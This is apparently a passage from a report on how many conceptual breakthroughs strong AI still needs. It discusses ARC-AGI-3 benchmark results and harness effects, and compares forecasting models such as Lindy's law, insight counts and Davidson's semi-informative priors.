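This gap has narrowed quickly. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, reports that Astra scored 100 percent on OpenAI's "eight-needle" test with texts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, and 96.3 percent with texts of up to a million. The test hides eight similar items in a long text and checks whether the model can find the right one, so it mainly measures retrieval. Reasoning over a long text, such as noticing that two chapters contradict each other, is much harder. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra did worse than its predecessor on a separate test of this kind of reasoning.

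### World models and planning

A world model predicts what will happen next if an agent takes a particular action. In symbols, it is a function

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ),

where sₜ is the state of the world at time t and aₜ is the action. An agent with a good f can plan by trying out many sequences of actions in simulation and choosing the one that ends best. DeepMind's MuZero learned such a function for Go, chess and Atari games without being given the rules, and planned with it at a very high level.

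The physical world is harder because most of its detail is unpredictable. A network trained to predict every pixel of a video uses much of its capacity on details like the movement of leaves. LeCun proposes predicting an abstract description of the next scene that leaves such details out. In 2025 his group at Meta trained a network called V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then plan movements such as picking up an object and putting it down elsewhere, for robot arms in laboratories that were not in its training data. These plans cover seconds, while people can plan over years. Hassabis gives the example of a student who spends four years on a degree to get a better job in ten years.

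Hassabis thinks that video generators are already a partial world model. To make a realistic clip of pouring water, Google's Veo has to capture something about how liquids move, though he admits that its physics is not completely accurate. The AAAI panel's chapter on AI with a body points out that a system that only watches videos learns which events tend to follow others, but one that acts can test whether one event causes another. The chapter also says that a body is not strictly necessary for this. Its contributors had so far seen no intrinsic obstacle to human-level robots, and thought that some or even most of the building blocks might already exist.

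Scaling alone may not extend a function that predicts a few seconds of video to planning years ahead, because small prediction errors build up at each step. If each step has a 99 percent chance of being right, the chance that 100 steps are all right is only about 37 percent. People avoid this problem by planning at several levels. For example, a student plans to take an exam in June but leaves planning the bus journey until that morning. Researchers have worked on such hierarchical planning since at least the early 1990s, but no method has become standard the way attention has.

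### Generalisation and new theories

Sutskever used two students of competitive programming to explain why AI models generalise poorly. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and does almost as well. He thought the second would have the better career, and that today's models resemble the first. They do very well in tests similar to their training but make elementary mistakes in ordinary work.

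Developers have mainly responded by making training more varied, so that fewer situations are new. That helps, but it doesn't reduce the amount of practice models need, and nobody knows whether that would still matter if training were varied enough. Astra's results are still uneven. TNW reports large gains in long tasks that require professional knowledge, but declines on tests of banking support and scientific programming. At launch, Astra's score on the overall index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis was no higher than that of the model it replaced.

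Hassabis wants systems that invent theories, but it is similarly unclear how to train them. A computer can check a proof or run a program immediately, so developers can reward a model for correct answers millions of times. A new theory in physics may take years to test, and there is no automatic way to score how interesting a question is. Hassabis said that no number of solved Erdős problems would close the gap between answering questions and thinking of good ones, because the second is harder. Mathematicians may reasonably disagree about how much harder it is, since a difficult proof often requires new concepts too.

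### A gap that closed within six months

Claims about missing abilities are most useful when someone builds a test for them before the answer is known. The ARC Prize Foundation, which the AI researcher François Chollet co-founded, did this for learning in unfamiliar surroundings. In *ARC Prize 2025* (January 2026), the foundation announced a test that "requires new AI capabilities to succeed", listing exploration, planning, memory, goal acquisition and alignment. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (March 2026), a survey of work on the foundation's tests, concluded from early results that even systems good at fixed puzzles lacked the autonomous learning central to human intelligence.

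The test consists of 135 small video games that the ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, designed to need no language or outside knowledge. Players get no instructions. They have to work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it, and then apply what they have learned to harder levels. Scores depend on the number of actions. As The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains, the score for each level is

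(human actions ÷ AI actions)²,

up to a maximum of 1. If the human baseline is 10 actions and the AI takes 100, it scores 1 percent for that level. This rule makes it very difficult to score well by trying everything.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* covers 160 replays of games that two leading models played very badly. The models often noticed what an action did but failed to draw a general rule from it. In one game, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 learned how to rotate a bucket by the fourth step and how to pour paint by the sixth, but never worked out that it should aim the bucket before pouring. In another, it completed the first level in 37 actions despite a mistaken theory of the controls, then got stuck on the second level because it kept that theory. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 mistook one game for the arcade game *Breakout*. ARC Prize's staff linked these failures to weak world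 models and poor continual learning.

Scores then rose quickly. The table gives results with the foundation's standard software, on games it keeps private. The Decoder reported the first score, the blogger Alberto Romero reported the middle two in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, and the last comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Model | Date of result | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the best at launch | March 2026 | 0.37% |
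| Claude Opus 4.8 | By July 2026 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% |

With different software, Astra scored 99.9 percent. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation's staff had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could solve the games, and they acknowledged that this had not happened.

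The foundation says that humans can solve 100 percent of the games, meaning that at least two people solved each one. OpenAI estimates from the foundation's records that the average tester would score 48 percent on the public games. Models that scored below 1 percent were clearly much worse than people, but the standard they had to reach was well above average human play.

### New ideas, scale or engineering?

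Engineering explains part of the rise. The software around a model, its harness, determines what the model sees, what it remembers and which tools it can use. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examines why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly. The standard harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and compacted old messages instead of deleting them. On the public games, the same model's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it produced a sixth as much text.

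Both changes let the model keep its notes, and neither is a breakthrough in any usual sense. The same two features raised Astra's score from 62.7 to 99.9 percent. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2 percent to completing every level with a harness built by Nvidia. So some of what looked like an inability to learn came from how the foundation ran the test.

But a better harness cannot explain the rise from 7.8 to 62.7 percent, because both models used the standard one. Changing the model added 55 points, more than the 25 points the new harness added for Sol or the 37 it added for Astra. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI tested Sol's settings on the public games and the foundation tested Astra on hidden ones. A harness written for particular games also doesn't help with others. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.6 with a hand-built harness scored 97.1 percent on a game the harness's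 makers knew and zero on an unfamiliar one.

OpenAI credits the model's own improvement to years of research and large-scale work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, but it hasn't said how much each contributed, so outsiders can't tell how much came from new ideas. The company may have found an important new method, trained a familiar kind of model on far more practice tasks, or both. The games in the main test were hidden, but developers knew the format from March onwards and could have trained their models on similar games. If closing the gap required a breakthrough, researchers made it either before the test appeared or less than six months afterwards.

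During the games, Astra recorded positions, rules and plans in a compact code that it made up as it played, such as "P=(24,20), empty, facing west". Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI system builds symbolic world models. He added that the key question is how robust the ability is, and that success on the test does not prove AGI. The notes support his view that symbols are useful for this kind of reasoning. They give less support to the idea that engineers need a breakthrough to add symbols, because a language model can apparently learn to write and use its own. OpenAI has published too little about Astra's design to rule out a built-in symbolic part.

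### Which gaps the result leaves open

Astra learned each game by keeping a record of it while its parameters stayed fixed, so it started each new game with nothing learned from earlier ones. The foundation uses "continual learning" to mean carrying a lesson from one level to the next, which is a much smaller achievement than learning a job over several months. To test the larger ability, researchers could give a model months of varied work, remove its notes, and check whether it had improved at the job without getting worse at anything else. Still, ARC-AGI-3 weakens the common argument that a system with fixed parameters cannot adapt to anything really new. If good notes are enough for most practical purposes, strong AI may need less continual learning than a brain does.

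The games are also simpler than most of life. The foundation points out that their rules are fixed, the same action always has the same effect, and each game has a definite goal. In real work, a manager's staff may disagree about the goal, or a biologist's experiment may fail for an unknown reason. The foundation does not claim that Astra is AGI.

People who list gaps have tended to underestimate how fast a measurable gap can close. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* reports that scores on Chollet's first test, ARC-AGI-1, stayed below 20 percent for years. In the 2025 competition on its successor, the best team scored 24 percent with limited computing power. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored over 90 percent on both tests. The foundation looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, so each new version starts with low scores. A low first score therefore shows that a gap exists,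 but it is almost no help in predicting whether closing the gap will take a breakthrough.

Gaps without a good test have lasted longer. In January 2025 Hassabis listed reasoning, hierarchical planning, long-term memory and the invention of new hypotheses as missing. A year later he still listed nearly all of them, though he asked for better long-term reasoning instead of reasoning in general. These abilities may be harder to develop, but developers also find it easier to improve whatever they can score automatically, and nobody can yet score a ten-year plan or a new theory quickly. Hassabis's one or two breakthroughs might therefore turn out to be new ways of training on slow and uncertain results, which would help with both planning and scientific theories.

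## How long would the remaining breakthroughs take to find?

Two people can agree that strong AI needs one or two more breakthroughs and still disagree by decades about when it will arrive, because they expect different waiting times for the next breakthrough. Nobody can calculate when a particular idea will occur to someone, so forecasters have looked at how often similar ideas have turned up, how long ago the last one came, and how many years of research have passed without producing strong AI.

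### A constant rate of insights

In 2018 the Median Group, a small research group that works on global risks, made a dated list of the insights behind AI. It defined an insight as a basic advance in understanding that lets machines do more without using more resources, which is close to what this report calls a breakthrough. The list goes back about 2,000 years to Han dynasty China, according to the post *More Insight Timelines*. The group based its forecast on discoveries it considered at least as significant as the LSTM, the 1997 network design for processing sequences, according to Epoch AI's review of AI forecasts. It fitted a straight line to the running total since 1945, thereby assuming that insights arrive at a constant rate.

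The waiting time then follows from simple algebra. Suppose that strong AI needs N insights in all, and that researchers have found a fraction f of them in T years. They have found fN insights at a rate of fN/T per year, and (1 − f)N insights remain, so

remaining time = (1 − f)N ÷ (fN/T) = T × (1 − f)/f.

From 1945 to 2026, T is 81 years.

| Share of the insights already found (f) | Years until the last one |
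|---|---|
| 95% | 4 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 75% | 27 |
| 50% | 81 |
| 10% | 729 |

The total number of ideas, N, cancels out, so a forecaster can count the transformer as one idea or ten, as long as she counts past and future ideas at the same level of detail. But the wait depends heavily on f, the fraction of ideas already found. If six ideas are missing and researchers have found 54 of the same size, f is 90 percent and the wait is 9 years. If they have found only six, f is 50 percent and the wait is 81 years.

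The starting date matters almost as much. Greg Brockman estimates that OpenAI is 70 to 80 percent of the way there, which would imply another 20 to 35 years if the work began in 1945, or about three to five years if it began with OpenAI's founding in 2015. The formula also assumes that researchers found all the known insights after the starting date. If they found a fifth of them before 1945, the rate since then is a fifth lower, and the wait grows from 9 years to 11.

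Since nobody knows f, the Median Group's model lets users enter their own probabilities for it or use a Pareto distribution, which allows for the possibility that a great many insights remain. If researchers have found n insights and still don't have strong AI, a Pareto distribution puts the chance that it needs more than m at (n/m)^α, where α is a number the user chooses. At a constant rate, the number of insights is proportional to the number of years, so the chance of finding the last one within s years is

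1 − (T/(T + s))^α.

Epoch AI reports that the model gives strong AI a 4 percent chance of arriving by 2030, 8 percent by 2050 and 15 percent by 2100, with a median date after the year 3000. The review groups strong AI with transformative AI, so these figures could apply to either.

These low figures come mainly from the Pareto distribution rather than the list of insights. Starting from 2018, an α of about 0.22 gives 3, 8 and 15 percent for the same three dates. With an α of 1, the same straight line gives 14, 30 and 53 percent. Doubling the number of known insights would have a 14 percent chance of completing the set if α is 0.22, and a 50 percent chance if α is 1. The history of AI can't show which α is right, because nobody has ever completed the set.

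Epoch AI asked eight members of its staff how much they trusted each of five forecasting models. On average, they gave the insights model a weight of 0.03 out of 1, compared with 0.50 for Cotra's biological anchors. Six of the eight gave it 0.02 or less, and the highest weight was 0.15. According to the review, the model's constant rate of discovery could be too optimistic if researchers found the easy insights first, or too pessimistic if growing investment speeds up discovery. The model also leaves out computing power, which contributed more to past progress than new ideas did. The low weight therefore seems fair for forecasting the date, but the formula is still useful for checking whether someone's beliefs about past and future ideas are consistent.

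### Time since the last big advance

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), Scott Alexander replies to the many people who say that strong AI is too far off to worry about because large language models can never get there and the field needs a new paradigm. He grants for the sake of argument that a new paradigm is necessary, and asks how new it would have to be.

Alexander pictures the history of AI as a family tree and asks how recent an ancestor strong AI would share with today's chatbots. The brain is a neural network, so he thinks strong AI will very probably be one too, and will probably use deep learning. LeCun and Marcus mostly think the field took a wrong turn later, with the transformer and the language models built on it. If they are right, the missing idea might be about as big as the transformer, which came out nine years before the essay. If the wrong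 turn was earlier, the missing idea might be as big as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010.

To estimate the wait, he uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted t years will probably last about another t. Here the thing that lasts is the gap between one big advance and the next. If the last comparable advance was t years ago, the chance of another within s years is

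s/(t + s).

This formula follows from assuming that the present is a random moment in the gap. If the gap lasts L years, the fraction already passed, t/L, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The next advance comes within s years if L is no more than t + s, which means t/L is at least t/(t + s). The chance of that is 1 − t/(t + s), or s/(t + s).

The chance reaches 50 percent when s equals t, and 25 percent when s is a third of t. An idea as big as the transformer therefore has a 25 percent chance of arriving within 9 ÷ 3 = 3 years, and one as big as deep learning has the same chance within 16 ÷ 3 ≈ 5 years. Alexander points out that people who expect language models to succeed think strong AI will take about that long. So even someone who is sure that a new paradigm is necessary should take seriously the possibility of strong AI by about 2030.

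That conclusion is reasonable, but the same formula also gives a 25 percent chance that an idea as big as the transformer will take more than 27 years, and a 10 percent chance that it will take more than 81. Alexander treats the law as an upper limit on the wait because the number of AI researchers is growing so fast, but without that argument the law supports a long wait as well as a short one.

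The result also depends on the past advance chosen for comparison. Alexander's landmarks include test-time compute and the multilayer perceptron, an early network with more than one layer of adjustable parameters. The table adds backpropagation, which he leaves out.

| Last comparable advance | Years ago | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-time compute (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
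| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Backpropagation (1986) | 40 | 13 years | 40 years | 120 years |
| Multilayer perceptron (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

The median wait ranges from 2 to 59 years, and we can't tell from the formula which row is right. That depends on how hard the missing idea is to find, which nobody will know until someone finds it. Recent advances may also look bigger than they are because nothing has replaced them yet. A historian in 2050 might leave test-time compute off the list, as Alexander left out backpropagation.

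Lindy's law uses only the date of the last advance and ignores how long earlier gaps lasted. Alexander's list has no landmarks between the multilayer perceptron in 1967 and 2010. In 1976, the formula would have given a 50 percent chance of the next landmark by 1985. It would also have given a 21 percent chance of waiting until 2010 or later, so the long gap doesn't refute it, but someone relying on the median alone would have been off by 25 years.

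The present may also not be a random moment. A commenter on *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines* observes that the number of people wondering when strong AI will arrive is much larger in later years than in earlier ones. If that number doubles every five years, about half of everyone who ever wonders will do so in the last five years before strong AI arrives. A randomly chosen person from this group should then expect to wait about five years, however long ago the last advance was. But the number of people wondering is poor evidence of how close strong AI is, because interest in AI also grew rapidly during earlier booms, and the same reasoning would have led people to expect strong AI within a few years each time.

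Alexander's argument is much weaker if more than one idea is missing. His formula also follows from assuming that big advances arrive at a constant but unknown rate, that all rates were equally likely to begin with, and that none has arrived for t years. Under those assumptions, the chance of finding k ideas within s years is

(s/(t + s))^k.

The chance of finding one idea as big as the transformer within nine years is 50 percent. It falls to 25 percent for two such ideas and to less than 2 percent for six. The median wait is 9 years for one idea, 22 for two and 73 for six. Alexander therefore has a good answer to someone who thinks one new paradigm is missing, but not to someone who thinks several are.

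### Ideas that arrive at random

A simpler model assumes that the rate is known and steady. Ideas arrive at random, one every m years on average, and the chance of a new one in the coming year is the same however long ago the last one came. Over s years, researchers find s/m ideas on average. If x stands for s/m, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − e^(−x), and the chance of finding at least k is

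1 − e^(−x) × (1 + x + x²/2 + … + x^(k−1)/(k − 1)!).

Suppose, for example, that one idea arrives every seven years on average and the period is 14 years, so x is 2. The chance of finding at least one idea is then 1 − e^(−2), or 86 percent, and the chance of finding at least two is 1 − 3e^(−2), or 59 percent. These inputs are only examples, because the seven years is the gap between Alexander's dates for deep learning and the transformer, and a single gap is very little evidence for a rate.

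| Ideas needed, one after another | Average wait | Chance within 14 years | Chance if the rate is uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 years | 86% | 67% |
| 2 | 14 years | 59% | 44% |
| 6 | 42 years | 2% | 9% |

The last column uses Alexander's formula with t equal to 7, which gives the same average rate but leaves the true rate unknown. This uncertainty makes researchers less likely to find one or two ideas in time, because the rate might be very low. It makes them more likely to find six, because they could find that many in 14 years only if the rate were unusually high.

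The table assumes that researchers have to find the ideas in sequence. If they can look for all six at once, and each search would succeed after seven years on average, the chance of finding all six within 14 years is

(1 − e^(−2))⁶ ≈ 42 percent.

Searching in parallel raises the chance of finding all six ideas from 2 percent to 42 percent because six searches that each produce an idea every seven years need about six times as much research as one. If the researchers from the single search divided their time among the six problems, and moved to the remaining ones whenever they solved one, they would still find one idea every seven years, and the chance of finding all six would still be 2 percent. Working in parallel helps only by making room for more researchers.

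AI research fits neither case exactly. Different laboratories work on memory, world models and continual learning at the same time, but some ideas depend on earlier ones. The transformer is built around attention, for example, so attention had to be invented first. Researchers also can't look for an idea they don't know is missing, and some gaps may become visible only once systems are good at everything else.

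The number of ideas needed can also shrink. If one breakthrough provided both continual learning and better memory, researchers would have one fewer to find. Several ideas might also fill the same gap. If any one of three would be enough, and each would take seven years on average to find, the chance of finding at least one within 14 years is 99.8 percent. The number of missing abilities is therefore a poor guide to the number of discoveries needed, and using it in the formula will probably overestimate the wait.

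In early 2023, Carmack estimated that the past decade had produced a handful of insights and that half a dozen were still to come. If a handful means five, one arrived every two years. By the same formula, six more would take about 12 years on average, until about 2035, and the chance of having all six by early 2030 would be only 14 percent.

That is much lower than the 60 percent chance of "clear signs of life" that Carmack gave for 2030. His toddler-like system might need only some of the six ideas, or he may expect more people to look for them than in the past. Unless something like this is true, his count of ideas doesn't support his date. The count fits an arrival in the 2030s better, which would still be earlier than many older forecasts.

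### Counting failures instead of ideas

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, estimates when strong AI might arrive without counting the ideas it still needs. He imagines someone isolated since 1956, when the field of AI began, who is told only how much research people do each year and that strong AI does not exist yet. He asks what chance this person should give strong AI of arriving by a certain date. He defines strong AI as computer programs that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

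Davidson starts with a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. When something has failed n times in a row, and nothing else is known about it, the rule gives the next attempt a 1/(n + 2) chance of success. If each year since 1956 counts as an attempt, there had been 64 failures by the end of 2020, so the chance of success in the next year was 1 in 66. The chance of success within 16 years, by the end of 2036, was about 20 percent.

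Davidson rejects this result because of what the rule implies for 1956. With no failures yet, it gives a 1/2 chance of strong AI in the very first year, which is far too high for such an ambitious technology. He replaces the 2 in the formula with a larger number, X, so that the chance of success in the next year is 1/(X + n). The chance of success within s years is then

s/(X + n + s − 1).

With an X of 300, the chance of strong AI by 2036 is 16/(300 + 64 + 15), or about 4 percent.

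This is Alexander's formula with X − 1 years added to the years of failure, n. Setting X to 300 therefore has the same effect as assuming that researchers had already failed for 363 years by 2020. Alexander gets a much higher chance because he counts only the nine or sixteen years since the last big advance. The two chances are for different events, since a new paradigm might not be enough for strong AI.

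Davidson chose X by comparing strong AI with other kinds of technology, including ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build, and technologies that transform work and society. He prefers an X between 100 and 1,000, and thinks values below 50 or above 3,000 would be hard to justify. An X of 100 gives a 9 percent chance of strong AI by 2036, and an X of 1,000 gives about 1 percent.

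A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, Epoch AI's explanation of the report, thinks it makes no sense to speak of a "first trial" in AI research, let alone to give it a probability, and concludes that the method is useless. That goes too far, because any forecast that starts from ignorance needs an assumption of this kind, and Davidson states his openly. But he agrees that X matters more than any other input and that there is little evidence for choosing it.

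Far more people work on AI now than in 1956, so calendar years may also be the wrong thing to count. Davidson tried counting each percentage increase in total researcher-years as an attempt, and then each percentage increase in the computing power behind the largest systems. His central estimate for 2036 was 4 percent with calendar years, 8 percent with researcher-years and 15 percent with computing power. The estimates rose because research and computing were growing quickly, so the period to 2036 would contain many more attempts than you would expect from its 16 years.

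He then combined the three versions, with a 10 percent initial weight on strong AI being impossible. This gave an 8 percent chance of strong AI by 2036 and 20 percent by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave 1 to 18 percent by 2036 and 5 to 35 percent by 2100.

Davidson also tested what happens if strong AI requires several separate achievements, in parallel or in sequence. Requiring several lowers the chance of success in the first few decades after 1956 but makes little difference to the estimate for 2036. In the model of random arrivals, however, requiring six ideas instead of one reduces the chance from 86 percent to 2 percent. The results differ because the random-arrivals model assumes that all six ideas are still to be found, while Davidson makes no assumption about how many achievements were already complete by 2020. There may have been six at the beginning and only one left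 by then.

Davidson's method therefore suits someone who has no idea how many breakthroughs remain. It also ignores almost everything people have learned about AI. With an X of 300, the yearly chance of success fell from 1 in 364 in 2021 to 1 in 370 in 2027, because the only new input was six more years without strong AI. In those years, AI went from GPT-3 to systems that can solve research-level mathematics problems. Davidson intended his figures as a starting point to be revised using other evidence, and that evidence now matters much more than the starting point.

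Epoch AI's staff trusted his model more than the Median Group's and gave it an average weight of 0.28. Epoch AI also notes that models of this kind put a lot of probability on dates centuries away, and suggests that these dates most likely represent futures in which strong AI needs several breakthroughs that nobody has foreseen. People who gave a date from their own judgment expected strong AI much sooner, with a weighted average chance of 57 percent by 2050, compared with 27 percent for the models.

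Later forecasters have mostly stopped counting ideas or failures. Davidson's own later model, as the AI Futures Project describes it, estimates the computing power needed for training and how much AI will speed up research. The AI Futures Project relied on the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, but says in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that this method has "huge weaknesses". One is that nobody knows what task length would show that an AI could replace a company's human programmers, or whether any finite length would. Even so, both methods use much better data than the waiting-time models.

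### Harder ideas and more researchers

All these estimates are too optimistic if ideas are getting harder to find. Researchers try the easy ideas first, so each new one may take more work than the last. Economists have measured this in the chip industry. By the 2010s, keeping up the usual pace of improvement took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

Alexander accepts that later ideas may be harder to find, but he replies that growing fields also attract more researchers, and that the two effects usually cancel out. For example, if each idea takes twice as many researcher-years as the one before, and the number of researchers doubles every seven years, a new idea still arrives every seven years. Ideas could have become harder to find in this way despite the Median Group's roughly constant rate since 1945, because AI research grew enormously over the same period.

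A constant rate in the past therefore doesn't guarantee a constant rate in the future. If the number of researchers in this example stopped growing, the next three ideas would take about 10, 20 and 40 years. If the number doubled every three and a half years, they would take about 5.5, 4.3 and 3.8 years, and the gap between later ideas would settle at about three and a half years. Alexander argues that the number of AI researchers has been growing faster than in any earlier scientific field, and he expects AI systems to add to that number. This makes a faster rate of discovery more likely than a slower one over the next decade. The growth can't continue for many decades with human researchers alone, because most of the people who could do the work would already be doing it.

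There is some evidence that AI progress has sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds strong evidence of faster progress in three of four measures, compared with a single straight trend since 2023. The speedup seems to come from reasoning models. But one new method can speed up progress on many tests at once, so the speedup doesn't show that new methods are arriving more often.

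The total number of researchers matters less than how many of them are looking for the missing idea. Alexander doesn't expect the leading companies to risk much on new paradigms while making language models larger keeps improving them. He thinks that if scaling stopped working, the companies would turn to proposals they already have and find one that works after a few months of confusion. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten doubts that the companies are holding back, since they are in a race and have every reason to try whatever might work. But the commenter agrees that they won't put full effort into the search until scaling runs into trouble.

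If Alexander is right about this, the years since 2017 are a poor measure of how long a determined search would take, because relatively few people were looking for a replacement for the transformer. That is a good reason to expect a shorter wait once more people start looking. But a few months would be enough only if someone has already had the right idea and it only needs a large-scale test. Researchers knew about attention three years before the transformer, and about backpropagation more than twenty years before deep learning took off. Catastrophic forgetting still has no good enough solution after about four decades. Continual learning, at least, seems more likely to take several years than a few months, even with much more money and many more people.

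## How much would a missing idea delay strong AI?

A missing idea delays strong AI only if everything else is ready before it. While some researchers look for the idea, others build data centres, improve training data and fix smaller problems, and strong AI needs all of that too. The delay is therefore

time to find the idea + time to turn it into a working system − time that everything else would take,

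or zero if the result is negative. Suppose that everything else takes four more years. An idea that takes one year to find and two to develop then causes no delay, but one that takes nine years to find and two to develop causes a delay of seven. AI systems that do research might shorten both stages.

### From the transformer to ChatGPT

Google researchers published the transformer in June 2017, and OpenAI released ChatGPT nearly five and a half years later, in November 2022. The original transformer translated sentences, and its largest version trained for three and a half days on eight graphics processors. In 2018, OpenAI trained its first GPT to predict the next word in thousands of books.

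OpenAI spent much of the next two years making the network larger. By mid-2020, GPT-3 had used more than 10,000 times as much training computation as the original transformer. One of Nvidia's H100 chips does about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at best, and developers get perhaps 40 percent of that in practice. A data centre with 100,000 of them could therefore repeat GPT-3's training in

3 × 10²³ ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 7,500 seconds,

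or about two hours. Existing data centres would save most of those two years.

They would save much less of the two and a half years between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. GPT-3 was good at continuing a text but often failed to follow instructions. OpenAI improved this by training it further on people's ratings of its answers, which took less than 2 percent as much computation as the original training. Researchers had already published a way to train neural networks on human preferences in June 2017, the same month the transformer paper came out. OpenAI spent the time collecting ratings, learning how to use them with language models, and deciding to release the result.

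With today's data centres, the five and a half years might have been about three and a half. Developers would probably also lose less time to doubt. In 2018 few people expected a larger next-word predictor to write working programs, and OpenAI didn't publish its first systematic evidence that bigger language models keep improving until 2020. A company with a promising method today would test it at several sizes and scale it up if the results held. One to three years from idea to widely used system seems a reasonable guess.

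Some ideas would be quicker to put into practice. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparable one, with its training method, four months later. But both companies were adding a new kind of training to language models they already had. A method meant to replace language models would have to compete with years of engineering. If it ran badly on graphics processors, it might also need a new chip, which usually takes years to design and manufacture.

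### Byrnes's case for a short path

Steven Byrnes, who thinks one gaming card is fast enough for strong AI, argued in 2025 that developing it would take very little time once researchers have the right idea. He points out that groups of people can write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without help from any other intelligent beings. Byrnes thinks language models will never do this without people, however much developers add to them. Since human brains can do it, he concludes that brains use a different and better algorithm.

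Byrnes infers that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core", and he looks for it in the cortex, the folded outer part of the brain. The cortex has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. Byrnes regards it as a fairly uniform learning algorithm that starts with random connections. The instructions for it have to fit in a small genome that also describes the rest of the body, including hair follicles. Like Yudkowsky, he also points out that evolution had little time to change the brain after humans and chimpanzees separated.

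Byrnes thinks language models lack this core and get nearly all their power from imitating human text. Imitation gives them many abilities quickly, but he expects it to stop helping near the limit of what people already know. Children can go beyond imitation. For example, deaf children in Nicaragua who grew up without a sign language created one together, with its own grammar. He points out that a language model trained without any grammatical text would not start producing it.

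He guesses that strong AI with the right algorithm could train from scratch on something like one gaming graphics card. He also says it would need a thousandth of the training computation of 2022's language models. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and a thousandth of that is 2 × 10²² FLOP, or a fiftieth of the lifetime anchor.

These two guesses don't quite match. Ten H100 chips at full speed would take about 23 days to perform 2 × 10²² FLOP, close to the couple of weeks Byrnes expects training to take. An RTX 4090, at 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, would take more than seven years. Training on that card in the "many months" he allows would require the algorithm to be roughly ten times more efficient still.

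Byrnes thinks that once such a system did anything impressive, researchers would need at most about 30 person-years of further work, over no more than two years, to make it far better than people at almost everything. He compares it to AlphaZero, which needed a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human player but very little more to become far stronger than any human. He also expects the vast literature on the brain to fill in details quickly once someone understands the outline. He estimated that the discovery was probably 5 to 25 years away, so he expects finding the idea to take up nearly all of the wait.

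In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes looks for support in the history of language models. He estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer and Chinchilla's rule, have reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of ten. As a check, he uses nanochat, a program by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving might break down as

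6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better algorithms) × 2.5 (software tuned to the hardware) × 8 (better data) = 600.

If researchers quickly get close to the best a method can do, they would not need long to make a newly discovered method efficient. Byrnes doesn't consider the comparison strong evidence, and he notes that he has never trained a language model.

### Replies to Byrnes

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI-safety researcher, expects weaker versions of the new algorithm to appear first. Researchers would probably have a version that needs a thousand times as much computing as a brain before they had one that needs only as much as a brain. By Byrnes's figures, training the earlier version would take 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a twenty-fifth of what xAI used for Grok 4, so a large company could easily afford it. Developers could also combine an early version with language models. Greenblatt therefore expects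 someone to automate much of AI research on a large cluster more than a year before anyone could train a superhuman system on a gaming card.

Greenblatt also doubts that a simple core means fast development. He thinks a 30-page guide could explain the core of today's language models, but developing them still took years. Go programs also spent years within the range of human skill, and he estimates that an AlphaZero-like system needs 30 to 300 times more computation to go from skilled to strongly superhuman play.

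Another critic argues that evolution could only have found the brain's algorithm in small steps that were each useful, so parts of it should be useful to engineers too. Byrnes answers that until nearly all the parts are in place, they may do nothing that language models can't already do. Greenblatt's point is more convincing, because a company with a large data centre can get useful results from a crude version of the algorithm. But if crude versions work, strong AI could arrive before anyone finds the efficient design, so the point doesn't imply a longer wait.

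The history of neuroscience is a better reason to expect a long wait. Byrnes himself says that dozens of theories about the cortex's layers contradict one another, and that the simulations based on them are unimpressive. One reader saw no compelling reason to expect a field that has already searched for so long to succeed within five or ten years. Byrnes compares the problem to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that might have an elegant proof that nobody has found, but this comparison gives no reason to think the search is nearly over.

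Cheap computing gives some reason to expect that a missing idea would be found sooner now than in the past. A commenter estimated that 3 × 10²³ FLOP, his rough figure for a human lifetime, cost about $200,000 in 2025 and would cost about $30,000 in 2030. Many laboratories can now test a theory of the cortex at that scale, which earlier neuroscientists could not do.

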